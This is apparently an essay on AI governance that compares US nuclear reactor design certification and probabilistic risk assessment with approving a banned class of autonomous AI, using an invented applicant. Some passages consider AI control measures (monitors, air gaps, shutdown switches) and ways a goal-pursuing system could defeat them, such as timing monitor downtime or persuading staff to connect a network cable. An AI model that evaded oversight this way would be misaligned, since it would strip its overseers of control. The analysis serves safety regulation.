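# Nuclear reactor design certification as a model for certifying general autonomous AI

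## Reactor design certification and the question of resuming general autonomous AI

Design certification is the procedure by which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) approves a reactor design. A company submits an essentially complete design. NRC engineers review it in stages, an independent committee of experts reports on its safety, the public comments, and the commissioners vote. Unlike most product regulators, the NRC makes its decision before anyone builds a reactor to the design.

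That feature would matter most after a ban. Suppose a government has prohibited the most capable and independent kind of AI, and some years later a company asks to build it. Nobody can test the system first, because the decision is whether to build it at all. Whoever decides will have to rely on documents, results from weaker systems, and the arguments of people with money at stake. The NRC makes decisions under similar conditions, and its rules set out in unusual detail how it does so.

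### The NRC and the hazard it regulates

The NRC licenses civilian reactors in the United States and regulates them from design to dismantling. It took over this work from the Atomic Energy Commission in the 1970s and has up to five commissioners at its head. The National Academies' *Nuclear Regulation in the United States* (2023) describes its task as providing "reasonable assurance of adequate protection of public health and safety". It also has duties toward national security and the environment.

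A power reactor splits uranium atoms in its fuel to produce heat, which makes steam to turn a turbine and generate electricity. Each split releases neutrons that split further atoms, and operators control the rate of this chain reaction. The split atoms leave behind intensely radioactive fragments, called fission products, which build up in the fuel as the reactor runs. Operators can stop the chain reaction within seconds, but they cannot stop the fission products from decaying and giving off heat, so the fuel still needs cooling after shutdown. If cooling fails for long enough, the fuel melts, and fission products may get past the barriers around it and into the air.

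People argue about how likely a reactor is to release fission products, but they agree on what a release is, so the NRC knows what it is guarding against. *Part 52—Licenses, Certifications, and Approvals for Nuclear Power Plants*, in the eCFR (the government's continuously updated online code of regulations), requires a standard plant to have "an extremely low probability" of accidents that could release large quantities of fission products. The applicant has to name the barriers that an accident would breach before a release and calculate the dose to a person at the edge of the site.

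### Three routes to a working reactor

The older route, Part 50 of the NRC's regulations, has two steps. A company first obtains a construction permit. The NRC examines the site closely at this stage but needs only a general description of the reactor. During construction, the company applies for an operating license, which it needs before loading fuel. According to the National Academies, every US power reactor was licensed this way except Vogtle 3 and 4 in Georgia. The route lets a company start building before the detailed engineering is finished, but the NRC may later demand expensive changes to a nearly complete plant. That risk is financial, because the plant cannot have a nuclear accident before fuel is loaded.

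In 1989 the NRC added Part 52, which settles the hard questions early in licensing. A company can apply for a combined license to build and operate a reactor. Before loading fuel, it must complete the inspections, tests and analyses listed in the license and meet their acceptance criteria (together called ITAAC). If the application cites a certified design, the NRC does not review that design again, so one review can serve many sites. Matters that the NRC settled in the certification stay settled unless significant new information calls them into question, a protection known as issue finality.

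The National Academies note that certifications and combined licenses tend to freeze a reactor design before builders have found its problems, and that each later change may need new approval. They also put the applicant's cost of assembling the tests, analyses and documents for an operating or combined license at many hundreds of millions of dollars, well above the NRC's fees.

Part 53 is the newest licensing route. The NRC presented it as a way to license advanced reactors across their whole lives, including types that do not use ordinary water as coolant. It took effect on April 29, 2026, and is optional for applicants, as Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors* explains. The two older routes, Parts 50 and 52, remain open (Morgan Lewis, *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors*, 2026). They largely fit the large water-cooled reactors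 of the existing fleet, and Orrick's *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors* (2026) observes that many newer designs fit them poorly. The older rules drew on decades of experience with one kind of reactor, so they were less useful for other kinds. In July 2026 the NRC proposed a further 553-page licensing overhaul, which Patel (2026), in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, described as possibly the most consequential in a generation.

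### A certification lets nobody build

Certifying a reactor design does not give anyone permission to build it. Part 52 states that a standard design certification "is a rule", meaning that the NRC adopts it as it adopts any other regulation, with a published proposal and a period for public comment. The definition of "license" in the same eCFR text includes early site permits, combined licenses and manufacturing licenses, but not design certifications. A designer may apply for certification even if nobody has applied to build the plant. The certification lasts 40 years, and a company could hold it for all that time without building anything.

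On December 4, 2026, the NRC withdrew a rule that would have renewed the certification of the AP1000, the reactor type at Vogtle 3 and 4. EconoTimes' *US nuclear regulator withdraws AP1000 certification renewal rule* reports that the NRC did so because of an adverse comment on a companion proposal. The withdrawal was not an order to any plant.

This separation is attractive for AI because a regulator could study a proposed system thoroughly and publish its conclusions without allowing anyone to build it.

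### General autonomous AI and the conditional ban

General autonomous AI means AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work and pursue goals with little human direction. The computer scientist Stuart Russell set a higher bar when he told a US Senate subcommittee that general-purpose AI "can do autonomously everything that humans can do", at lower cost and greater scale (Russell, 2023, *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*). "Superintelligence" refers to still more capable systems, which outperform all humans at most or nearly all cognitive tasks. A law would have to adopt one of these definitions, and that choice would determine who needs permission for what.

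A conditional ban states in advance what would end it. The best-known proposal of this kind is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, a short petition launched in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence that would last until there is both "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". The petition has more than 71,000 signatures but no legal force.

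An official of some kind would have to declare both conditions met, but the statement does not name one or specify how broad the consensus must be. The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), cites a US poll in which 64% of respondents opposed developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. The poll, which the ban's organizers released, is evidence of support for the ban, but it offers little guidance on how to measure support for ending it.

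As worded, the first condition requires scientists to agree that superintelligence *will be* done safely, which is a prediction about the people doing it as well as the technology. Scientists might agree that a safe method exists and still doubt that a particular company would follow it.

### Two decisions that are easy to confuse

The question of resuming general autonomous AI combines two separate decisions: whether anyone may build a banned class of AI (the lifting decision), and whether one developer may build a particular system (system approval).

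Russell, who signed the statement, described it in terms that nearly merge the two. In a comment Hardin quotes, he called it "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", but simply a proposal to require adequate safety measures. On that reading, a developer who can demonstrate safety may proceed, and system approval is the only approval needed. But the statement's second condition does not fit that reading. Even if a company proved its system safe to every expert's satisfaction, the public might still not want it because of what it would do to, say, jobs or the distribution of power, and no test of the system could resolve that objection.

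Reactor certification is a form of system approval. Congress had made the separate decision to allow nuclear power long before, in the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which let private companies own and run reactors under license. Part 52 governs plants licensed under section 103 of that act. To certify a design, the commissioners must find, among other things, that the design conforms with the act and the regulations, that the applicant is technically qualified, and that issuing the certification would not be "inimical to the common defense and security". These findings concern the design or the applicant, not whether the country should have nuclear power.

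A government that used certification to decide whether to lift an AI ban would therefore be relying on a procedure that assumes the answer. Engineers would be deciding a question that belongs to legislators or, worse, a favorable technical finding about one system would be treated as public consent to the whole class. The episodes in which US reactor licensing stopped and later resumed are closer precedents for lifting a ban.

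Still, the two decisions cannot be kept entirely separate. Legislators considering whether to lift a ban will want to know whether any system could pass review, and a real application would be the most informative evidence. Scientists will also find it easier to agree about a specific design than about a category. The first application after a ban would probably inform both decisions, which is a good reason to settle beforehand which body makes each one.

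### Who has proposed a nuclear model for AI

Most of the published proposals concern system approval, and the nuclear element in them is smaller than the frequency of the comparison suggests.

In 2023 testimony, Russell argued that providers in nuclear power, aviation and pharmaceuticals must show that a product meets safety criteria before they deploy or sell it. Russell added, "If that's not possible, so be it." Russell also identified the weak point of the comparison. Reactor regulators can require designs that follow an accepted template with reasonably well-understood safety properties, but AI had no such template. Russell said that if the main methods for making models behave were reactors, they would "leak radioactivity continuously and explode frequently". Nor, in Russell's view, did anyone know how to write a criterion that would prohibit only the systems that pose an existential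 risk. Training methods have changed a good deal since then, but AI still has no accepted template.

A second question is when developers should need permission. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart, Korinek and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a license to develop a model from a license to deploy it widely. It considers the deployment license closer to normal practice in high-risk industries, citing drug approval, and considers licensing of either kind justified only for the most dangerous activities. After a ban, a deployment license alone would come too late, because the ban prohibits development.

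In *Certified Safe*, Salvador (2024) proposes a scheme that covers both stages. A developer would need a training authorization before training a model with more than a set amount of computation. The authorization would record details of the model, a timetable and estimates of how its capabilities would progress, and the regulator would verify the agreed safety and security measures. The regulator would monitor training, during which it and the developer would write down the requirements for legal deployment and the experiments to test each one. The developer would run the experiments after training. If the model passed, the regulator would issue a card stating the conditions for deployment.

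Salvador draws mainly on the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) type certification of aircraft, not on the NRC. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a study of how AI restrictions would fare under the US Constitution and administrative law, also takes certification from the FAA, and it takes stage-by-stage control of development from the Food and Drug Administration. From the NRC it takes accident prevention, which in its AI examples means isolating a system from networks and preventing theft or escape of the model. Mark and Scher conclude that courts would probably uphold a requirement for approval, provided Congress passes a new law to authorize it. They worry more about speed, since agencies make rules slowly and AI moves fast.

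The choice of aviation has a drawback. Aircraft certification depends heavily on flying a prototype, and drug approval on giving the drug to volunteers. Both work because a failure at that stage harms a limited number of people. If a general autonomous system could escape its developers' control during training or testing, the prototype would pose the full hazard. The NRC's procedure is more relevant here because an application must contain enough information "to reach a final conclusion on all safety questions associated with the design" before certification. Even so, the NRC does not decide from drawings alone, and its rules provide for prototype plants to test new safety features.

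*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI. They fall into four areas: the early development of a transformative technology, international security, international institutions, and domestic safety regulation. The work on domestic safety regulation is the newest and, Hatz found, quite optimistic, with several authors treating the NRC as a possible blueprint for an AI regulator. The reviewed works also list serious differences between AI and nuclear technology: AI is software, so it is hard to monitor; it changes quickly; private companies lead it; and no event comparable to Hiroshima has produced agreement about its dangers.

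Hatz's central finding is that the nuclear analogy can be useful without serving as a template. It supplies concepts, makes ambitious policies easier to discuss, and helps identify what will fail. A nuclear policy that could not work for AI is still instructive if one can explain why. This is persuasive, but Hatz's sample of 43 works includes only those that engage with a nuclear case or theory and go on to make recommendations for AI. It would therefore omit an author who looked at the nuclear record, found nothing useful in it and stopped there.

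### An invented applicant

An invented company, Larkfield, makes the comparison easier to test. General autonomous AI has been banned for some years, and Larkfield asks to train a single system of the banned kind, one that could carry out research projects lasting months with little supervision. It has an architecture, a training plan, a guarded data center, and test results from smaller systems that the ban allowed, but it has not yet trained the system itself. Judging by the nuclear routes, Larkfield might be asking for any of several things.

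| Reactor step | What it allows | Counterpart for Larkfield |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic Energy Act of 1954 | Private companies may apply to own and run reactors | A law that ends the ban on the class |
| Design certification | No building; it settles safety questions for later applicants who cite the design | Approval of the architecture, training method and safeguards |
| Construction permit | Building, before the NRC has settled the whole design | Permission to train |
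| Operating license | Loading fuel and running the plant | Permission to run the trained system |
| Combined license | Building, then running once checks show that the plant matches its license | Permission to train, then to run if the system matches the application |

The comparison is awkward for the construction permit. A reactor builder can start with a general description because an unfueled plant cannot release radioactive material, and the NRC can still refuse permission before the fuel arrives. Larkfield's system acquires its abilities during training, when developers also run it many times, so a dangerous system could already be running before the second decision. Before training, Larkfield would therefore have to settle much of what a reactor builder under Part 50 can leave until the plant is nearly finished.

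## How safe a design must be shown to be

How much would Larkfield have to show before training begins? Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Standard Design Certifications*, the NRC may certify a reactor design only if it finds "reasonable assurance" that the design conforms with the Atomic Energy Act and the NRC's own regulations. This standard requires less than certainty, and the regulations attach no percentage to it.

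That phrase is too vague to design a reactor from, so two kinds of standard make it specific. Fixed engineering rules set out the equipment a plant must have and the accidents it must survive. Risk estimates cover how often a plant would still fail despite those rules.

### Rules that take the accident for granted

The engineering rules start with the general design criteria in Appendix A to Part 50, which set minimum requirements for water-cooled plants like those the NRC has already licensed. One criterion requires two independent ways of controlling the chain reaction, working on different principles, so that operators can still shut down the reactor if the control rods jam. For other kinds of reactor, the criteria are only guidance, and the applicant must propose its own.

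A water-cooled plant also puts several barriers between the fission products and the public. Metal tubes hold the fuel, a steel vessel and its pipes hold the tubes and cooling water, and a containment building encloses them all. Engineers call this defense in depth, meaning that each layer should still work if the one inside it fails.

The applicant must then analyze accidents that the NRC has prescribed, including a broken pipe that lets cooling water escape, a loss of alternating-current power, and a disturbance to the reactor in which the control rods fail to go in. The designer must also address fires, earthquakes, and the relevant requirements that followed the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where a reactor core partly melted.

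The dose calculation is an example of this kind of rule. The applicant must assume that fission products have already escaped from the core into the containment, with the reactor at the highest power contemplated. It may assume that the containment leaks only at a rate it expects to be able to demonstrate, and it may count the effect of any systems that clean the air inside. It then calculates where the weather would carry the leaked material. A person at the boundary of the exclusion area, the ground immediately around the plant, must not receive more than 25 rem in any two-hour period. The same limit applies to a person who stays at the outer edge of the low population zone, a wider ring, while the whole radioactive cloud passes. A rem is a unit of radiation dose weighted for its effect on the body, and 25 rem is about forty times what an average American receives in a year.

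The calculation does not consider how likely the radioactive release is. This is a strength because the method needs no accident statistics, and an applicant cannot avoid it by arguing that the core will never melt. But fixed rules protect best against the accidents their writers anticipated, and regulators added the Three Mile Island requirements because the earlier rules had not prevented that accident.

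### How much risk may remain

Regulators also wanted to know how much risk remained once a plant met every rule, and how much of it to tolerate. The NRC adopted a first set of safety goals in 1983, evaluated them, and issued the final version in 1986. The goals compare the risk from a plant with the other risks its neighbors face. An average person near a plant should face a risk of prompt death from a reactor accident no greater than 0.1 percent of the risk of prompt death from all other accidents. The risk of fatal cancer from the plant's operation should not exceed 0.1 percent of the fatal cancer risk from all other causes.

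If accidents of every kind kill about 5 in 10,000 people a year, the first goal allows a plant to add an annual risk of death of 1 in 2 million. The choice of 0.1 percent was a judgment, and many industry commenters thought 1 percent more appropriate, which would have allowed ten times the risk. The goals are a policy statement, not a regulation, but they have influenced how the NRC decides whether to demand changes at existing plants.

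Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that other regulators set different limits. The UK's nuclear regulator treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed 1 in a billion per flight-hour.

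Applying goals like these requires an estimate of a particular plant's risk. The estimate comes from probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), and an application for design certification must describe its PRA and the results. The section of Part 52 that requires this sets no figure for the results to meet. It gives a numerical dose limit but requires only that serious releases be extremely improbable. In its severe accident policy, the NRC nevertheless affirmed a belief that a new design "can be shown to be acceptable" for severe accidents, those bad enough to damage the core.

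### A small event tree

In a PRA, analysts start with something going wrong and trace each way the plant could respond. They draw these responses as an event tree, which branches wherever equipment or an operator can succeed or fail. To find the chance of failure at a branch, they often use a fault tree, working backward from the failure to the stuck valves, dead batteries and human mistakes that could cause it. A real assessment has a vast number of branches, but the example below has only three and uses invented numbers.

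Once in 20 years, a storm cuts the plant off from the grid. Two diesel generators should then start and power the cooling pumps, but 1 time in 200 both fail. If they do, a pump driven by the reactor's steam should take over, but it fails 1 time in 20. Its controls run on batteries, so even if the pump works, the crew has to restore power before the batteries run down. The crew fails 1 time in 25.

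| After the plant loses grid power | Calculation | Frequency per year | Core |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generators start | 0.05 × 0.995 | 0.04975 | Safe |
| Generators fail, steam pump works, crew restores power | 0.05 × 0.005 × 0.95 × 0.96 | 0.000228 | Safe |
| Generators fail, steam pump works, crew does not restore power | 0.05 × 0.005 × 0.95 × 0.04 | 0.0000095 | Damaged |
| Generators fail, steam pump fails | 0.05 × 0.005 × 0.05 | 0.0000125 | Damaged |

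The last two rows add up to 0.000022 a year, or about one core-damage accident from this cause every 45,000 years. Analysts would repeat the calculation for broken pipes, fires, floods and everything else they could think of, then add the results to get the core damage frequency. They would then estimate how often the containment would fail as well.

The tree puts the chance of both generators failing at 1 in 200 because they share a fuel supply, a maintenance crew and a site, and one flood can disable both. Suppose each one fails to start 1 time in 50. If the failures were independent, both would fail together 1 time in 2,500, and the estimate would improve to one accident in about 570,000 years. A single assumption about shared causes thus changes the result more than twelvefold, and analysts rarely have much data to base it on.

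### What 1 in 10,000 means

A regulator who expects many plants of one design has to set the safety limit for each with the whole fleet in mind. If the limit is one core-damage accident per 10,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year), a single reactor running at that limit for 40 years has about a 0.4 percent chance of an accident. A fleet of 100 such reactors accumulates 4,000 reactor-years over the same period, and its chance of at least one accident is about 33 percent (1 − 0.9999^4,000).

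Confirming the rate by experience is harder. Suppose a fleet has run for *n* reactor-years without core damage. To conclude with 95 percent confidence that the true rate is below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, *n* must be large enough that a fleet with that rate would have had less than a 5 percent chance of avoiding core damage. This requires 0.9999 to the power *n* to be below 0.05, so *n* must be about 30,000. (The shortcut is to divide three by the target rate.) A fleet of 100 reactors would need to run for 300 years without core damage.

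No new design can pass that test before approval. Core damage has been too rare for anyone to measure its rate, but pumps, valves and generators fail often enough for engineers to count the failures. In a PRA, engineers multiply the probabilities of these failures to estimate how often core damage would occur.

### The record of PRA

The calculated probability is only as reliable as the tree, though. The first large attempt, the NRC's 1975 Reactor Safety Study, put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. Critics objected that its analysts could not know they had found every path to a melt, and that they had understated their uncertainty. In 1978 a review group appointed by the NRC agreed that the uncertainty was understated. The NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary in January 1979, two months before the accident at Three Mile Island.

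A reactor at Chernobyl followed in 1986 and three at Fukushima Daiichi in 2011. That makes five wrecked cores in roughly 20,000 reactor-years of commercial operation worldwide. The resulting rate, one per 4,000 reactor-years, is five times the study's estimate. Counting the partial melts at some early reactors would raise it further.

Defenders of PRA dispute this count. The 1975 study examined two American plants, while Chernobyl was a Soviet design without a Western-style containment. The Fukushima reactors all failed because of one tsunami, so they count as one event. The United States has had one such accident since the study, in a total operating history of about 5,000 reactor-years. If the true rate were 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of at least one accident over that history would still be more than one in five. The defenders add that the study had drawn attention to small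 leaks and operator errors, the combination behind Three Mile Island, when regulators were concentrating on large pipe breaks.

The reply largely defends the American estimate, or at least shows that the record cannot refute it. It is a weaker defense of PRA as a general method. At Fukushima a single tsunami knocked out the backup power of several reactors, and analysts are likely to underrate this kind of shared cause or leave it out of the analysis.

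Comparisons between similar plants also cast doubt on the risk figures. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a nonprofit that has long criticized nuclear regulation, compared the risk studies of sister plants. Sequoyah and Watts Bar in Tennessee share a Westinghouse design and an owner, yet the original figures made an accident about 13 times more likely at Watts Bar. Recalculation cut that to twice as likely. Sister plants can have different risks because their sites and equipment differ, but most of this gap probably came from the calculations. The group also found that a backup shutdown system in General Electric plants had been much less reliable in service than predicted. PRA seems more trustworthy for finding a plant's weakest point than for producing a single risk figure, so an AI regulator would have less reason to borrow it for the figure.

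### Russell's 1 in 100 million

Stuart Russell has proposed a numerical limit for AI. In pretrial testimony on December 2, 2025, in Elon Musk's case against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, Russell put the extinction risk that humanity would accept as reasonable at "closer to 1 in 100 million per year". He based this on the background risk from asteroids and similar hazards. Reports disagree about the figures, but PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI* quotes the exchange.

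In an interview published the same month, *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025), Russell gives a range of 1 in 100 million to 1 in a billion for AI, basing it on an acceptable meltdown rate of 1 in 10 million a year. The New World's *Germansplaining*, an account of a talk in Munich, gives the meltdown rate as 1 in a million. The AI figure varies less across these reports than the nuclear figure used to support it. Reactors have melted down hundreds or thousands of times more often than either nuclear figure allows, so Russell's argument is stronger when he bases it on asteroids.

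Russell's limit for AI does not seem too strict when compared with an older proposal for nuclear power. Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, recount that Chauncey Starr, an engineer who helped found risk analysis, suggested an upper bound for reactors of 1 death per 10,000 people a year and a lower design target of 1 in 100 million. An extinction would kill everyone, so each person's risk of dying that way equals the risk of the event. Russell's limit is therefore the same, per person, as Starr's design target for a power station. Anyone who thinks it worse to lose everyone at once than to lose the same number of people separately, with survivors to carry on, would want an even lower limit.

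Published estimates of the actual risk are far above Russell's limit. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 percent, according to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). Spread over ten years, that is about 1 percent a year, a million times the limit. The same paper cites an estimate of about 50 percent, with no time frame, from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI. At the low end, *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists the AI researcher Yann LeCun at below 0.01 percent. Even 0.01 percent, spread over the rest of this century, would be more than 100 times the limit.

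Such figures are opinions, and Russell testified, "I can't say where the other widely quoted risk estimates come from". They cannot show that a system exceeds the limit. But under certification the applicant bears the burden of proof, and an applicant whose own staff put the risk at 10 percent would have a hard time persuading anyone that it is 1 in 100 million.

Operating experience could not show that a system meets the target rate. Dividing three by that rate gives the time the system would have to run without causing an extinction, which is 300 million years, or about a thousand times as long as modern humans have existed. If an extinction did occur, no one would be left to observe it or anything after it. Running many copies at once would not shorten the wait, because copies of one model share the same trained parameters and therefore the same flaws, much as two generators on one flood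 plain are exposed to the same flood.

The fleet calculation also applies here, because Russell's limit is for the whole human race. A regulator would have to divide it among all the systems it approved. If 50 systems each carried a risk of 1 in 100 million a year, and the risks were independent, the total would be about 1 in 2 million a year. Whoever lifts the ban would need to set the total risk allowed, and whoever approves Larkfield's system would need to know how much of that total it may use.

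### Attempts to calculate the risk of AI

With experience ruled out, the evidence would have to come from analysis. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) presents a version of PRA for this purpose. Assessors list a system's capabilities, what it knows, and what its tools and access let it do, then trace how these could lead to harm in society. They place the likelihood and severity of each harm in broad bands, for instance a factor of ten wide, and record the evidence and assumptions behind each choice. A workbook then combines the bands into a report card. For unauthorized access to sensitive information, for example, assessors use the analysis to identify possible lines of attack and run tests for evidence on whether they succeed.

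Wide probability ranges are the honest choice where nobody has historical data, but the uncertainty compounds when the probabilities are multiplied. If a pathway has four steps and each probability is uncertain by a factor of ten, the result can range over a factor of 10,000. That may be precise enough for deciding which danger to work on first, but it would rarely be enough to distinguish 1 in 100 million from 1 in 10,000.

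Wisakanto and colleagues explain why the nuclear method does not fully transfer to AI. An analyst can split a power grid into generators, lines and breakers, look up or model how often each fails, and combine the rates, but a neural network does not divide into separate components like these. It can also fail in ways nobody has anticipated. They compare the task to modeling "a control system whose logic could spontaneously rewrite itself during operation".

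Suppose Larkfield relies on a monitor that checks the system's actions, a network with no connection to the internet, and a switch that cuts power to the computers. If each failed 1 time in 100, independently of the others, all three would fail together 1 time in a million. Multiplying the probabilities this way already underestimates the risk for diesel generators, because a shared cause can disable several at once. The problem is worse for a system that pursues goals, because it could deliberately make the safeguards fail together. It could wait until the monitor was down for maintenance, or talk an employee into plugging in a network cable.

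The method works better where people commit the harm and AI only helps them. Ziosi and colleagues describe risk models for cyberattacks that start from a baseline without AI, break an attack into steps, and estimate how much AI changes each one. Researchers have applied this approach to nine kinds of cyber risk. Cyberattacks predate AI, so past attacks provide data for the baseline. There is no relevant historical data for loss of control over an AI system, which is the danger that would matter most in an application like Larkfield's.

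Developers mostly avoid the calculation by using capability thresholds. A company commits to particular safeguards once a model can perform some dangerous task, such as giving real help with a biological weapon. These thresholds have the great practical advantage that tests can show whether a model has reached them. But as Ziosi and colleagues observe, a capability is only a stand-in for risk. It shows that a harm is possible, but leaves out much of what determines how likely the harm is, such as who might attempt it. Many developers also measure marginal risk, the amount a model adds to some baseline. If the baseline is the last model, or a competitor's, the total risk can climb with each release even though each addition looks small. The NRC's safety goals avoid this problem because they compare a reactor's risk with the risk from accidents such as car crashes and falls, rather than with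 the previous reactor's risk.

Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, doubt that estimates for rare or novel catastrophes can produce a clear threshold. They expect a very broad range of plausible values and advise setting thresholds with a margin of safety. Engineers add such margins to bridges and pressure vessels, where they know roughly how wrong their estimates might be. Nobody knows this for Larkfield's system, so the size of the margin would also be a guess.

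### Who decides what is acceptable

Khlaaf and West raise a more basic objection that better calculations would not answer. A risk threshold expresses how much risk a society will accept, and no society has decided that for AI. In their account, Starr held that technical experts in a democracy should only measure the risk and that others must decide whether to accept it. AI companies and safety organizations have instead made that decision themselves, appealing to an arms race and to "existential" dangers that Khlaaf and West consider speculative. Their main concern is military AI, where they believe this has lowered safety standards.

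Russell's limit would raise standards enormously, so that last complaint does not apply to it, but the objection about authority does. "The range that the human race would accept" is one computer scientist's judgment of what people would accept. Russell seems to agree that the choice is not his to make, since he has also urged governments to "set acceptable levels of risk for each type of consequence", as NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World* reports.

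Governments have been slow to define how much AI risk is acceptable. Raman and colleagues report that at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to define the thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable, and 27 countries and the European Union said they intended to define thresholds too. In April 2026, Ziosi and colleagues still listed how to set acceptance criteria tied to actual harms as an open problem.

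Writers disagree about the basis for a threshold as well as the number. Russell compares AI with natural hazards that people cannot avoid. *The Economics of p(doom)* instead examines how high a probability of catastrophe a benevolent planner would tolerate in return for faster economic growth. On that approach, the acceptable risk rises with the benefit, and two people who agree on every fact about Larkfield's system could still reach opposite verdicts because they value growth, or future generations, differently. The NRC's safety goals avoid this disagreement because they set the permitted risk by comparison with other risks, not by the value of the electricity.

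The nuclear precedent is less orderly than Khlaaf and West make it sound. The NRC settled its safety goals in 1986, after the United States had already licensed most of its present reactors. For decades, the country accepted a risk it had not quantified. A government deciding whether to lift an AI ban could do better by setting the limit before it considers applications. It could also follow the NRC's process of inviting public comment on a draft and holding a trial period before adopting the final version.

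### Design criteria and a worst case

If numbers cannot settle the decision, fixed engineering rules might help. Reactor designers have general design criteria because engineers had built and run similar plants and knew which features kept them safe. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) find that AI developers have little of this kind to offer. They examine safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. They write that AI safety cases tend to argue at the point of release that a system is safe because tests have not caught it doing anything bad. An aircraft is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development to reduce the chance of harm, and test flights without a crash are only part of the argument for its safety.

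A regulator could write some criteria for Larkfield today. The means of shutdown must not depend on any software the system can alter. The monitor must not come from the same base model as the system it watches, so that they are less likely to share a blind spot. No computer used in training may have a route to the internet. These rules are sensible, but they all concern containing the system, as the containment building does for a reactor. The AI counterpart of a rule for the reactor core would specify a way of training that reliably yields a system without dangerous aims, and AI still has no accepted template for that.

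The containment rules also have a gap when applied to AI, because nobody can state how large an accident they must contain. A reactor applicant has to declare the maximum power and the inventory of radioactive material. The 25 rem limit makes sense only because an accident cannot release more than the core holds and physicists can calculate how the dose falls with distance.

Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, defines risk as the product of the hazard, the value exposed to it, and how vulnerable that value is. Benthall is impatient with talk of extinction and complains that the hazard in it is just "AI", a term too imprecise to analyze. At its largest, the exposure is every human life from some date in the next decade until the sun burns out. Even for a regulator who does not share Benthall's impatience, a hazard that vague and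 an exposure that large leave no equivalent of a reactor's site boundary, where a person must not receive more than 25 rem.

Larkfield could try to bound the worst-case harm by limiting the system's computing power, its tools and its contact with people. Such limits work well for a weak system, but the harm that Larkfield's system could do after an escape depends on what it could work out and whom it could persuade. The more firmly the company can promise a small worst case, the less its system resembles the kind the ban was about.

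Larkfield could still use the approach behind the dose calculation, which requires no probabilities. The company could assume that training has gone wrong and produced a capable system that is trying to get out, much as a reactor applicant assumes that fission products have left the core. It would then have to show that its safeguards hold anyway, and the regulator would count only those whose strength the company could demonstrate. Engineers can demonstrate a containment's leak rate by pumping air into the building and measuring how much escapes. Larkfield could not test its safeguards as directly, because they would have to hold against a system more capable than any the company could lawfully use in the test.

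## Getting evidence about a machine that has not been built

Reactor designers face a milder version of Larkfield's problem, because a new kind of plant may depend on safety equipment that has never been used in a reactor. An application to certify a design must satisfy section 50.43(e) of the NRC's regulations, in eCFR's *Additional standards and provisions affecting class 103 licenses and certifications*, if the design differs significantly from the water-cooled reactors licensed before 1997 or uses simplified, passive or otherwise innovative means to stay safe. A passive system relies on forces such as gravity instead of pumps.

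### Two ways to support a new design

Applicants must use analysis, test programs, past experience, or a combination of these to show how each safety feature performs and that the features work acceptably together. A valve that relieves pressure, for instance, may also release water that another system needs to cool the core.

They also need enough data to check their computer models across normal operation, disturbances and specified accidents. This may be the most important part of the rule, because nobody tests a working power station by breaking its largest pipe, so the argument for safety at full size rests largely on computer predictions. The data must also cover a core that has settled into its regular refueling cycle, since a mix of new and used fuel behaves differently from a fresh load.

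The alternative is to build a prototype and test it over the same range of conditions. Under the eCFR definition, a prototype plant resembles the standard plant in all features and size, but may have extra equipment to protect staff and the public during testing. The NRC may also restrict where it is located and how it runs. Designers have a strong reason to choose the other route, because a prototype would require them to pay for an entire power station before the design is approved. Part 53 accepts the same kinds of evidence in any combination, according to eCFR's *Design requirements*.

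### A quarter-height reactor without fuel

Westinghouse relied on analysis and scaled tests for its AP1000 reactor. After an accident, the AP1000 cools its core with water that flows by gravity from tanks inside the containment. That water cannot flow into the reactor while steam keeps the pressure high, so valves open in four stages to let the steam out. If the last stage fails, the largest tank may not drain into the core in time.

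Engineers at Oregon State University studied this sequence in a test facility called APEX, described in NRC's *APEX-AP1000 Confirmatory Testing To Support AP1000 Design Certification*. APEX has a reactor vessel, steam generators, tanks and valves like those of the real plant, but 48 electric heater rods replace the fuel. Together the rods produce at most about 1 megawatt, while the AP1000's core produces 3,415 megawatts at full power, according to NRC's *Final Safety Evaluation Report Related to Certification of the AP1000 Standard Design* (2004). The rods need much less power because they only have to imitate, at reduced scale, the heat that fission products give off after shutdown, which is a few percent of full power and falls with time.

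APEX is a quarter of the real plant's height, and events in it take half as long because water falling a quarter of the distance reaches half the speed and takes half the time. The designers chose the pipe sizes, tank volumes and valve openings so that the important events would unfold as they would in the reactor.

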